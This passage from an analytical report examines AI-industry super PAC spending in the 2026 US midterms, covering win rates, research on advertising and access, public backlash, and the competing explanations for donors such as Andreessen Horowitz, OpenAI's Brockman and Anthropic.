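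Public First spent a much larger share of its money on losing candidates than Leading the Future did. Public First spent $13.2 million on Bores and nearly $1 million on Marques, so at least 54 percent of its money supported candidates who lost. Leading the Future spent about $7.1 million, or 19 percent of its total, on Graham, Jackson and Buckhout, who also lost. Both shares are minimums, because other candidates they supported may have lost too.

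But Leading the Future's unsuccessful share is 19 percent only if the $8.2 million it spent against Bores counts as a success because he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, was no friendlier to the industry. If that spending counts as a failure, the share rises to at least 41 percent. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that the network should have supported Bores, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

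Win rates in competitive races are more informative than overall rates, but they still don't measure the effect of money. A group that backs struggling candidates in close races may lose most of those races and still have moved votes in all of them. In a year like 2026, a losing record could also reflect how many Republicans the group supported.

### What the groups say they achieved

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios in July that it would "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Incumbents who would have won without its help can still be such champions, so the network can reasonably claim some success even if it changed few election results. But it would need to show that these lawmakers became more helpful after receiving its support.

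Stan reports that Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The claim is too strong, because most Republicans supported by either side in the closest races lost amid a national Democratic wave.

Brad Carson, the network's co-founder, had earlier told Politico that Bores's defeat was tactical but the race was a "strategic victory" because it showed how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Kovacevich replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Carson has a point about the money, since politicians could see that Bores's allies had far outspent Leading the Future, but all of that money went to a single losing campaign.

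Carson also credits pressure from Public First's super PACs with making OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI declined to comment to Politico. Opposition among OpenAI's own staff is another explanation, and the one reporters have linked to Greg Brockman's decision to withdraw a second planned gift.

In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. The concession was unusual because OpenAI's president was among Leading the Future's largest donors, but it was also convenient for a company trying to separate itself from an unpopular campaign. The general election results later gave more support to Altman's view.

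### What advertising can do

Election spending has historically correlated closely with winning (Fortune, 2026). But donors prefer candidates who look likely to win, so this correlation would exist even if advertising changed no votes. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees an advertisement or hears from a campaign.

*The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 such experiments with about 34,000 people, mostly on advertisements from the 2016 presidential race. On average, watching an advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and changed how they intended to vote by less than one percentage point. The effects were similar whether the advertisement was positive or negative, and whether a candidate or an outside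 group had paid for it.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which real campaigns contacted voters by methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Its best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero, but it found that contact did persuade voters in primaries and ballot measure campaigns. Most voters in a general election can rely on a candidate's party, which doesn't help primary voters choose between two Democrats.

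Television advertising seems to matter more in races where voters know less about the candidates. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared places that received different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018, and found much larger effects in contests for lower offices than in presidential elections.

This research helps explain why AI groups preferred primaries. Spending should make a difference in a congressional primary between little-known state legislators, such as Bores and Lasher. Voters' minds were much harder to change in South Carolina's Senate race, because they could choose by party.

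Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and where a Texas governor's advertisements ran (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). The advertisements had a strong effect on his support, but most of it disappeared within about a week. This finding supports Public First's decision to spend most of its money for Bores in the last two weeks more than it supports the theory that the earliest advertisements matter most.

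None of these studies tested a race like New York's, in which rival AI groups together spent about $27 million and the spending became news. When both sides advertise heavily, the effects of their ads may largely cancel out. An experiment on individual advertisements also cannot detect the publicity that Bores gained from being attacked.

### Whether donations buy access

The best evidence that donations buy access is a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A liberal political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members who lived in the district. Everyone who would attend had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were "local campaign donors", and told the rest that they were "local constituents".

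| Who met the visitors | Offices told they were constituents | Offices told they were donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Any senior official, including those two | 5.5 percent | 18.8 percent |

Offices that heard about the donations were more than three times as likely to provide a senior official, and about five times as likely to provide the member or chief of staff. Because the group assigned the descriptions at random, differences between the offices are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even so, more than 80 percent of the offices that heard about the donations did not provide anyone senior.

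The experiment measured meetings, not votes, and it involved ordinary donors. A super PAC that spends $1 million on a lawmaker's race may get a different reception, though probably not a colder one. Access is therefore a plausible reason for Leading the Future to spend $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres and $985,500 on Joseph Morelle, both Democratic members of the House from New York. White's *Election results* lists Torres's seat as solidly Democratic, so holding it could not have required general election money.

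If the network wanted access, its spending on safe seats may prove more useful than the $5.2 million it spent supporting Graham. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Leading the Future spent $10.6 million supporting Democrats. Kovacevich doubted in June that the spending would change much legislation. He expected a Democratic Congress to work on bipartisan AI regulation anyway.

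### The public backlash

Americans were already uneasy about AI when the campaigns began. Rogelberg cites an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 57 percent of voters said its risks outweighed its benefits. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 percent had fears or concerns about its growth. Stan reports that on election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

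The ballot measures are the strongest part of this evidence because people voted on the question directly. They are also the narrowest, since a voter can oppose a data centre for its electricity and water use without having any opinion about SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Rouhandeh found that members of Congress were divided on data centres too, with Republicans averaging 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on Newsweek's scale from 1 (sceptical) to 5 (strongly in favour).

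Dislike of AI did not make it the main issue for most voters. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Voters also did not punish every politician who was friendly to data centres. In Utah's Republican primary, Representative Blake Moore beat a state legislator who had attacked him for not opposing a huge data-centre project, according to Axios.

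Democratic campaigns nevertheless decided that criticising technology companies would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements on "tech accountability", on which campaigns and their allies spent an estimated $60 million. It found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned large technology companies. One of the 2026 advertisements used an AI super PAC's support for Buckhout against her in a close race in North Carolina.

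Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, and its broad category includes advertisements about tax breaks, electricity prices and politicians' links to billionaires such as Elon Musk. The count therefore doesn't show that candidates in 136 races promised to regulate AI models, but it suggests that few Democratic campaigns feared offending the industry, since campaigns usually test a message with voters before spending heavily on it.

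The super PACs may have added to this hostility by drawing attention to themselves. Bores told Sledge that the spending on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But electricity prices and fears about jobs would have made AI controversial without any super PAC, and no study has separated the super PACs' effect from the effects of these other causes.

### Whether legislators avoided AI bills

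Leading the Future could have succeeded without winning any races if its spending had deterred state legislators from proposing strict AI bills. Most of the visible evidence suggests that it did not. Doug Fiefia in Utah and Lasher in New York both won in June while supporting AI regulation, and Axios concluded from that week's primaries that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic".

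Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supports regulation, told Politico that Leading the Future was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the New York race, but that politicians did not seem to fear it much afterward. A person familiar with the network's strategy also told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. The network did not attack any other candidate before November. Legislators have less reason to fear the network if they expect no more such campaigns.

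Leading the Future borrowed its strategy from the crypto PACs, so crypto's losses may weaken the threat further. Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat in 2024, saying he would leave the Senate "thanks to our efforts", but in 2026 he won against an even larger campaign. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, wrote that the results upended what had seemed a reliable formula for turning money into political power.

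The people who speak publicly about standing up to the industry are those who did not back down. A legislator who quietly dropped a bill, or never wrote one, has no reason to announce it. Many candidates later ran advertisements about technology companies, which is hard to reconcile with Bores's claim that Democratic leaders were telling candidates to avoid the subject of AI. Such advice could still have affected the few legislators with the expertise to draft a bill like the RAISE Act.

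Candidates' refusals of AI money are weak evidence of what the spending achieved. A candidate can turn down a contribution from a company PAC, but a super PAC spends independently, so she can only disown its advertisements. She also loses nothing by disowning them if they run anyway.

Counting state bills would be a more systematic but crude test of the spending's effect. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. Most of those states had finished their sessions before Leading the Future launched that August. The total covers subjects from fake images to government use of AI, so it could rise even if bills aimed at the largest developers disappeared. A fall in 2026 could equally be due to President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

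A better test would track only bills that place duties on developers of advanced models, and compare each bill's introduced text with its final text. If Leading the Future's threat worked, legislators planning to run for Congress should have become less willing than their colleagues to sponsor such bills after November 2025, when the network named Bores as its target. Even a clear difference would not prove that the threat worked, because a legislator might prefer a moderate bill for reasons unrelated to campaign money.

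When Leading the Future first attacked Bores, the White House and the leading AI companies largely agreed that the industry should face as few rules as possible, according to Politico. By June 2026, the White House was taking more interest in regulating the most advanced models, and OpenAI was supporting stronger state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of those models.

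## What the spending shows about motives

In June 2026 Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions of dollars against Alex Bores, who wrote it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported the endorsement, which came around the time OpenAI presented the same law as a model for Congress. The spending is consistent with three explanations. The donors may never have minded the law much and attacked Bores to warn others. They may have changed their minds, or they may have disliked the original bill and found the weaker final version acceptable.

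Critics of Leading the Future and critics of Anthropic both treat political spending as proof of greed. One way to check this is to start with the reasons the donors give, then work out what each possible motive would lead them to fund.

### The reasons donors give

Andreessen Horowitz has explained its motives most fully. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) announced that the firm would fund candidates for the first time. He called its partners "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back candidates who supported a future built on technology and oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies". He compared AI with nuclear power, where he thinks bad regulation can kill an industry and make climate change worse. AI should obey the law, he wrote, but the government should not regulate "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs measure the computing used to train a model.

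Seven months later, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* that American power depends on start-ups and that large companies use regulation to block them. The threats they listed included a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets the owner hasn't sold). They said it would "absolutely kill" both start-ups and venture capital, their own business. When they endorsed Donald Trump that month, Fortune (2024) quoted them naming "the future of our business" alongside the future of technology and of America.

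The firm, which calls itself a16z, said more about AI in its later statements. In *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) asked the White House for a "competitiveness agenda" to keep the United States ahead. On its podcast, the firm argues that rules should cover harmful uses of AI, not model development. When Leading the Future launched, Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, wrote that the wrong policies risked "ceding the future of AI", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

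The super PAC's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, described their work as defensive. They said a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and keep American workers from benefiting, and that their network would be "the counterforce".

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said less. In a late December 2025 post on X (quoted in Business Insider, 2026), he wrote that the country must work with builders and researchers so that AI "is developed responsibly at home" and America stays "globally competitive". He did not explain in the post why a law like the RAISE Act would get in the way. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls running a weekly reading group on AI safety at his previous employer, the payments company Stripe, and thinking that helping AI go even slightly better would be the best use of his career. If his memory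 is accurate, he worried about AI before he had any money in it.

OpenAI states in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group" speaks for the company. Anthropic, which did give company money, said that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Meta's best-documented objection to a state AI safety bill is that SB 1047 would have discouraged developers from releasing models openly.

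None of these donors admits to any conflict between its interests and the public's, but their statements may still be true. People who think technology does enormous good have a reason to invest in it, and investing gives them a reason to keep thinking so.

### Five explanations and what they predict

Outsiders explain the spending in five main ways, and each implies a somewhat different pattern.

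| Explanation | What the spending should look like if it is right |
|---|---|
| Avoiding costly rules | Donors fight the terms that would cost them most, and stop when those terms go |
| Believing that restriction is dangerous | Donors oppose strict rules even when the rules cost them nothing or hurt their rivals |
| Burdening competitors | Large developers pay for strict rules that smaller ones can't afford |
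| Insuring against rivals' lobbying | Each side's spending follows the other's, and both keep reserves |
| Seeking contracts and favour | Money goes to whoever holds power, whatever they think about AI |

Most donors probably have several of these motives at once, so the question is how much of the record each one explains that the others don't.

### Avoiding costly rules

Audits are the clearest case of opposition to an expensive requirement. Neither California's law nor New York's ended up requiring them. In May 2026 Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, supported an Illinois AI safety bill but criticised its requirement for third-party audits of the most advanced models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* quotes the nonprofit's warning that audits could become "politicized or ineffective" if officials lacked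 expertise. Someone who wanted good audits could raise the same concern, but the nonprofit singled out the part of the bill that would cost developers money and might delay their releases.

OpenAI also supported a different Illinois bill, which would have shielded AI companies from liability. Fear of lawsuits explains that position much better than fear of AI or of China. Transformer reports that OpenAI dropped its support within weeks of complaints from its own staff and endorsed the stricter bill, SB 315. That bill includes an audit requirement, so a company concerned only with costs would have backed it only if it expected a worse law otherwise or wanted to calm its employees.

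The campaign against Bores fits this explanation badly, because nearly all of the spending came after Governor Hochul signed the weaker law, whose fines are trivial for OpenAI or Google.

Andreessen Horowitz's role is even harder to explain by direct costs. Most start-ups that a venture capital firm funds would have had no obligations under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act. The firm could still have lost money indirectly, since it may own shares in developers large enough to be covered, and its start-ups build products on other companies' models, including open models that Meta said SB 1047 might have kept off the market. It could also have feared that later laws would lower the thresholds. These concerns are reasonable, but an explanation that counts every indirect and future cost can account for opposition to almost any law, so the firm's opposition can't be used to test it.

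### Believing that restriction is dangerous

Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to the RAISE Act is evidence of sincere belief. The firm says it speaks for start-ups against large incumbents. If it cared only about its start-ups' profits, it might have welcomed a law that put duties on Google and Meta and left small companies alone. Instead it opposed the bill, as did another group it backs, the American Innovators Network, which also opposed SB 315. The firm has also consistently objected to regulating how models are built since Horowitz's 2023 post, and it makes similar complaints about rules for nuclear power and medicine.

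The belief that strict rules would give China the lead in AI is easier to test, because it should also affect what a company wants to sell to China. Nvidia told Congress that differing state rules would hold American AI back, while lobbying for permission to sell more advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Nvidia could reply that America is stronger if Chinese developers depend on American chips, which may be right, but this position would also sell the most chips. Leading the Future campaigns on beating China, yet its stated programme concentrates on domestic rules and contains little about chip exports, an issue on which its backers might disagree with one another or with the White House.

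Anthropic's position on China has the opposite problem, because the export controls that someone worried about Chinese AI would want also protect Anthropic's business. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about what national security requires, and each holds the view that suits its business. At least one of them must be wrong about the policy, whether or not it is sincere.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that removing safety oversight will make a country more secure by helping it dominate AI. He argues that the security problems AI creates call for stronger regulation. His argument bears on whether lawmakers should accept the China case, but McCune and Brockman could sincerely believe that case even if he is right.

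### Burdening competitors

The idea that companies want to be regulated comes from the economist George Stigler. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his 1971 article, which concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. For example, if a state makes every taxi driver buy a licence and issues only a few, the drivers who already have licences can charge more because nobody new can compete with them. Each driver gains a lot, while each passenger loses only a few dollars a year, so the drivers organise and the passengers don't. Economists call this regulatory capture.

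Dickinson applies this to AI and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He would rather leave most AI disputes to courts and existing law. Andreessen and Horowitz make a similar argument against Big Tech.

Most of the industry's money has gone towards fewer or lighter state rules. If Stigler's account described this industry, the largest developers would have been paying for strict ones. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) notes that OpenAI called for more regulation in 2023. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a demanding bill with the kind of threshold that spares small firms, and Meta and Google later put millions of dollars into industry-friendly candidates for state office.

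Large AI companies may also not need strict rules to keep rivals out, because entering the market is already expensive. Vipra and Korinek argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, since training one costs a great deal and running it costs little. A rival that can't afford the computing is kept out even without strict rules.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues put this question to people who work on AI policy, in 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the people approached worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to hurt competitors, and one of them said the worry about barriers to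 entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs billions.

Wei and colleagues therefore define capture more broadly than Stigler did. In their definition, capture occurs when industry influence results in a policy that harms the public interest. A company can capture policy by preventing a good law, but lobbying that fails or that improves a law is not capture. Sincerity doesn't matter, so an industry could capture a legislature while believing everything it told legislators. The hardest part, deciding what the public interest is, remains unresolved because people disagree about it. The interviewees suggested 14 different goals for regulation.

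Most of the interviewees, speaking 18 months before Leading the Future existed, did not think industry had captured American AI policy. Only four interviews treated donations and gifts as an important channel. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* they describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

Wei and colleagues point out that companies also accuse one another of capture when it suits them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Reverse regulatory capture*, names the tactic in which an industry warns about capture in order to stop regulation. Horowitz's complaint that Big Tech wants capture could be an example, although it could also be true. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have more often used existing regulations to their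 advantage than sought new ones to keep rivals out.

Some cases do fit the competitor explanation. Microsoft and Amazon reportedly backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let them buy Nvidia's chips ahead of Chinese customers. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested a subtler version, in which a large company asks for a law requiring what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 matches that description. Support from OpenAI or Google DeepMind would match it too, since both have published safety frameworks, but OpenAI instead asked Newsom for an alternative way to comply.

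### Moral and commercial allies

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, gave a better account of alliances like the one between Anthropic and AI safety campaigners. His 1983 example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because legal shops closed for the day. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban.

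People who apply the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI usually cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and Anthropic as the bootlegger. The theory applies equally well to opponents of strict rules. People who fear Chinese dominance, or who think technology will cure diseases and raise wages, make the moral case, while venture capitalists and chipmakers supply the money.

Yandle's account requires some supporters of a law to be sincere and others to profit from it, but a single company can be sincere and also profit. The account predicts that when a moral cause and a commercial interest push for the same bill, the version that passes should be one the commercial side can accept. SB 53 fits this prediction, because it passed with Anthropic's support after losing its audit requirement. However, a bill losing its toughest provision in the legislature is also consistent with many other theories.

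*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) shows how safety work can help a company resist regulation. Developers say that their tests of dangerous capabilities are rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, but that the science of testing is too new for lawmakers to write into statutes. OpenAI made the second argument to the federal government in 2023, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei made it about SB 1047 in 2024, calling the science's immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then improves the voluntary system but never makes the science look ready for legislation.

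Lobbying totals include none of the money spent on such research, so they may understate what companies spend on shaping rules. But Yew and Judge describe an effect and do not claim that companies developed the safety techniques as a trick. They say explicitly that the techniques may work. Amodei's argument could also have been correct in 2024. One way to tell is to see whether a company keeps making it as testing improves. Anthropic did not, since it endorsed SB 53 a year later and was asking for mandatory testing by July 2026.

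### Insurance against rivals

Public First is the best example of defensive spending, since its founders and several of its donors were responding to Leading the Future.

The same explanation is weaker for Leading the Future, even though its leaders called it a counterforce. When it launched in August 2025, no super PAC of similar size was campaigning for AI regulation, and groups that lobbied on AI risk had small budgets. Those groups were stronger in state legislatures and opinion polls. A donor who looked at SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act might well have felt outmatched there, but he was not responding to campaign spending by the other side.

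OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all sharply increased their lobbying budgets in 2025. Congress was considering limits on chip exports and on state AI laws that year, so each company had its own reason to hire lobbyists, though they may also have been responding to each other's spending. A jump in Anthropic's budget right after Nvidia's, in a quiet year for legislation, would have been stronger evidence that the companies were reacting to each other.

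Leading the Future may have kept $34 million unspent as insurance against opponents who turn up late, but the reserve is equally consistent with using the money as a threat.

### Contracts and favour

In September 2025, Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. According to *OpenAI’s president is a Trump mega-donor*, their donation to MAGA Inc. made up nearly a quarter of what the group raised in six months. MAGA Inc. does not choose candidates by their views on AI. If the Brockmans had wanted only to elect members of Congress who favour light AI rules, they could have given all $50 million to Leading the Future.

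The Brockmans' large gift to the president's group is the strongest sign of favour-seeking in the record, but it may also have an innocent explanation. The Trump administration was opposing state AI laws and promoting data centres, so a donor who believed in those policies would want to help it. Such a gift also earns goodwill while the administration is deciding on AI policy, and the Brockmans would have known that, whatever their other motives.

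Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had usually given to Democrats. After Trump won the 2024 election, he gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. But Gizmodo reports that his largest gifts in 2025 were $7,000 to a fund for Senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia. He appears to have made the inauguration gift as a courtesy to the winner while still supporting Democrats.

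Leading the Future's conduct doesn't fit this explanation well. Its launch annoyed the White House, partly because the group planned to help Democrats. Its spending on incumbents in safe seats fits the explanation better.

Anthropic's record also contains evidence of both self-interest and principle. It hired Ballard Partners, a firm close to Trump, days after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, as a company in need of political allies would. But the label followed a dispute about how the military may use Anthropic's models. An agreement worth up to $200 million was at stake, and a company interested mainly in contracts would probably have given way before the Pentagon applied the label.

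Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026, and take over in January, which will make donors' motives easier to tell apart. Donors to MAGA Inc. can be expected to start giving to Democratic leaders, including some who want strict AI rules, if they want favour but not if they act on belief.

### Why companies spend so little

Government decisions on AI may be worth many billions of dollars to these companies, yet the companies spend only millions trying to influence them. All five explanations have to account for this gap. The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why political money was so scarce when the rewards seemed so large.

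Suppose, for illustration, that defeating a law is worth $1 billion to a company, and that spending $10 million raises the chance of defeat by two percentage points. The expected gain is $20 million, twice the cost. A company that cared only about profit should keep spending until an extra dollar added only a dollar to its expected gain. If it stops at $10 million, it probably thinks the next $10 million would achieve much less.

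In their 2003 article *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions changed votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no clear effect or seemed to work in the wrong direction. They noted that most campaign money came from individuals, who gave much as people give to a charity or a cause they enjoy supporting. Because politicians could raise what they needed from these people, companies had little leverage to trade money for policy, so they gave little.

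This account fits some AI donors better than others. The Brockmans, Larsen and Amodei gave their own money, and wealthy people give large sums to causes they care about. But Andreessen Horowitz gave through its management company and Meta spent corporate funds, so both look more like investors in policy. The 2003 article also predates super PACs and was published when federal law limited what anyone could give to a campaign. Still, Andreessen Horowitz could legally have given ten times as much in 2026 and chose not to.

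Free-riding explains part of the gap. If one company pays to defeat a law, all its competitors benefit, so each would rather let another company pay. But in a market with as few leading producers as Vipra and Korinek describe, the biggest firms should gain enough to pay anyway. Leading the Future somewhat fits this pattern, since nearly all of its disclosed money came from two sources. The threats that Chamon and Kaplan describe would shrink the visible sums further, because a donor whose threat works doesn't have to spend the money.

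The spending is weak evidence of motives because the sums are very small compared with what is at stake. Donors could give this much without much greed or conviction. Critics who say the industry must be terrified of regulation because it spent $37.6 million on candidates are reading too much into the figure, and so are supporters who say a company must be sincere because it gave $40 million.

### The argument that the warnings are insincere

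Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, and both companies have worked to weaken safety bills. Many people conclude that they can't mean what they say. The argument runs as follows:

1. A company that believed its own warnings would not pay to defeat safety rules.
2. AI companies paid to defeat safety rules.
3. So they don't believe their warnings, or else the reasons they give for opposing the rules aren't their real reasons.

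The super PAC money supports step 2 less than people often assume, because most of it came from donors who never gave such warnings. Andreessen Horowitz, which gave about two-thirds of Leading the Future's disclosed money, has argued since 2023 that AI will help humanity and that the danger is in restricting it, and its spending is consistent with that view.

OpenAI's role in the network is disputed. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message on May 3, 2026 that "four separate entities", including OpenAI, funded his project, and later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future said none of its groups had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman's gift to the super PAC, or he may have been describing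 the arrangement as people inside the network understood it.

Transformer also reports that people in AI policy circles believe Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, picked Vlasto to help lead the network. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane advised the group when it was starting and has no role now.

Lobbying is a better basis for step 2 because it can be established without tracing donations. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in its own name and with its own staff, and asked for an easier way to comply with SB 53. Anthropic obtained changes that weakened SB 1047, and one of its founders criticised the RAISE Act.

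Step 1 is the weakest part of the argument, because a person can fear AI and still think that a particular bill would not make it safer. The bill might regulate the wrong models, rely on tests that don't work yet, or slow down careful developers while careless ones elsewhere continue.

But a company that says it is racing only because its competitors are should want a rule that binds all of them, since the rule would let everyone slow down together. If it objects to a California law because it thinks Congress should act instead, it ought to say what Congress should require. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary reviews, with no binding federal rules to replace them, which is hard to reconcile with serious alarm about AI's risks. By June 2026 it supported mandatory federal reviews and an Illinois bill with outside audits, positions much more consistent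 with such alarm. Anthropic named changes it thought would improve SB 1047, moved towards support once it got many of them, and endorsed the next bill.

Even if steps 1 and 2 were both true, step 3 depends on the assumption that everyone at a company thinks alike. At OpenAI, employees pressed Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May 2026. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, said he disliked much of what he had heard about the network. The researchers who write the warnings and the executives who deal with legislators may all be sincere and still disagree. If they do, outsiders can see from the company's conduct which side prevailed, and that could matter more for public safety than what anyone believes.

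The advertisements are poor evidence of what the donors think of AI, because Leading the Future chose subjects likely to move Democratic voters. They do show that the network was willing to give voters a reason to oppose Bores that was different from its own. Its later support for the RAISE Act raises more doubt about its stated reasons, since it had cited the bill as its reason for opposing him. Even if the network objected only to the original version, that doesn't explain why it kept attacking him after a version it could accept became law.

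### Which evidence would tell the motives apart

Evidence helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose an observer thinks a donor is equally likely to be greedy or sincere. The percentages in this table are invented.

| What the observer learns | How likely if greedy | How likely if sincere | Chance that the donor is greedy, given this alone |
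|---|---|---|---|
| The donor funds a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| The donor drops its opposition once its own companies are exempt | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| The donor opposes a rule that costs it nothing | 10% | 50% | 17% |

Because the observer starts at even odds, the last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two. For the super PAC gift, that is 90 divided by 170, or 53 percent. A sincere donor would be almost as likely to make the gift as a greedy one, so learning about it raises the observer's estimate by only three points.

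Further gifts from the same donor add little evidence about motive. Ten independent pieces of evidence as weak as a single gift would together raise the probability of greed to about 76 percent. But repeated gifts aren't independent, because a donor who has given once, for whatever reason, will probably give again for the same reason. A long list of donations can therefore prove almost nothing about motive, even if it seems overwhelming.

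Spending against one's own profits would be much better evidence of motives than spending that serves them. Chris Larsen is an investor in Anthropic, and he wants a halt to training that would also stop Anthropic, which is good evidence that he means it. OpenAI employees who gave to Bores were helping a candidate whom their company's president was spending money to defeat. Greed doesn't explain their gifts well, though the gifts were small.

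Anthropic supports giving the government power to block model releases, which would also go against the company's interests if it became law. Until a bill is close to passing, Anthropic gives up little by supporting the idea. If a company kept lobbying for this power while it had a profitable model waiting for approval, that would be much stronger evidence of its motives than a policy statement.

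Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to the RAISE Act is the closest example here of a firm opposing a rule that would cost it nothing. The opposition would be fairly strong evidence of belief if the firm had no significant stake in any developer above the threshold, but about as uninformative as the gift in the table's first row if it held large stakes in several.

Private documents could show whether people say the same things in private as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which is a reason to discount public endorsements from every company, including Anthropic. Leamer's text messages, for example, contradicted a public account that both OpenAI and the network had given, which no FEC filing could have done, though the messages were about who paid rather than why.
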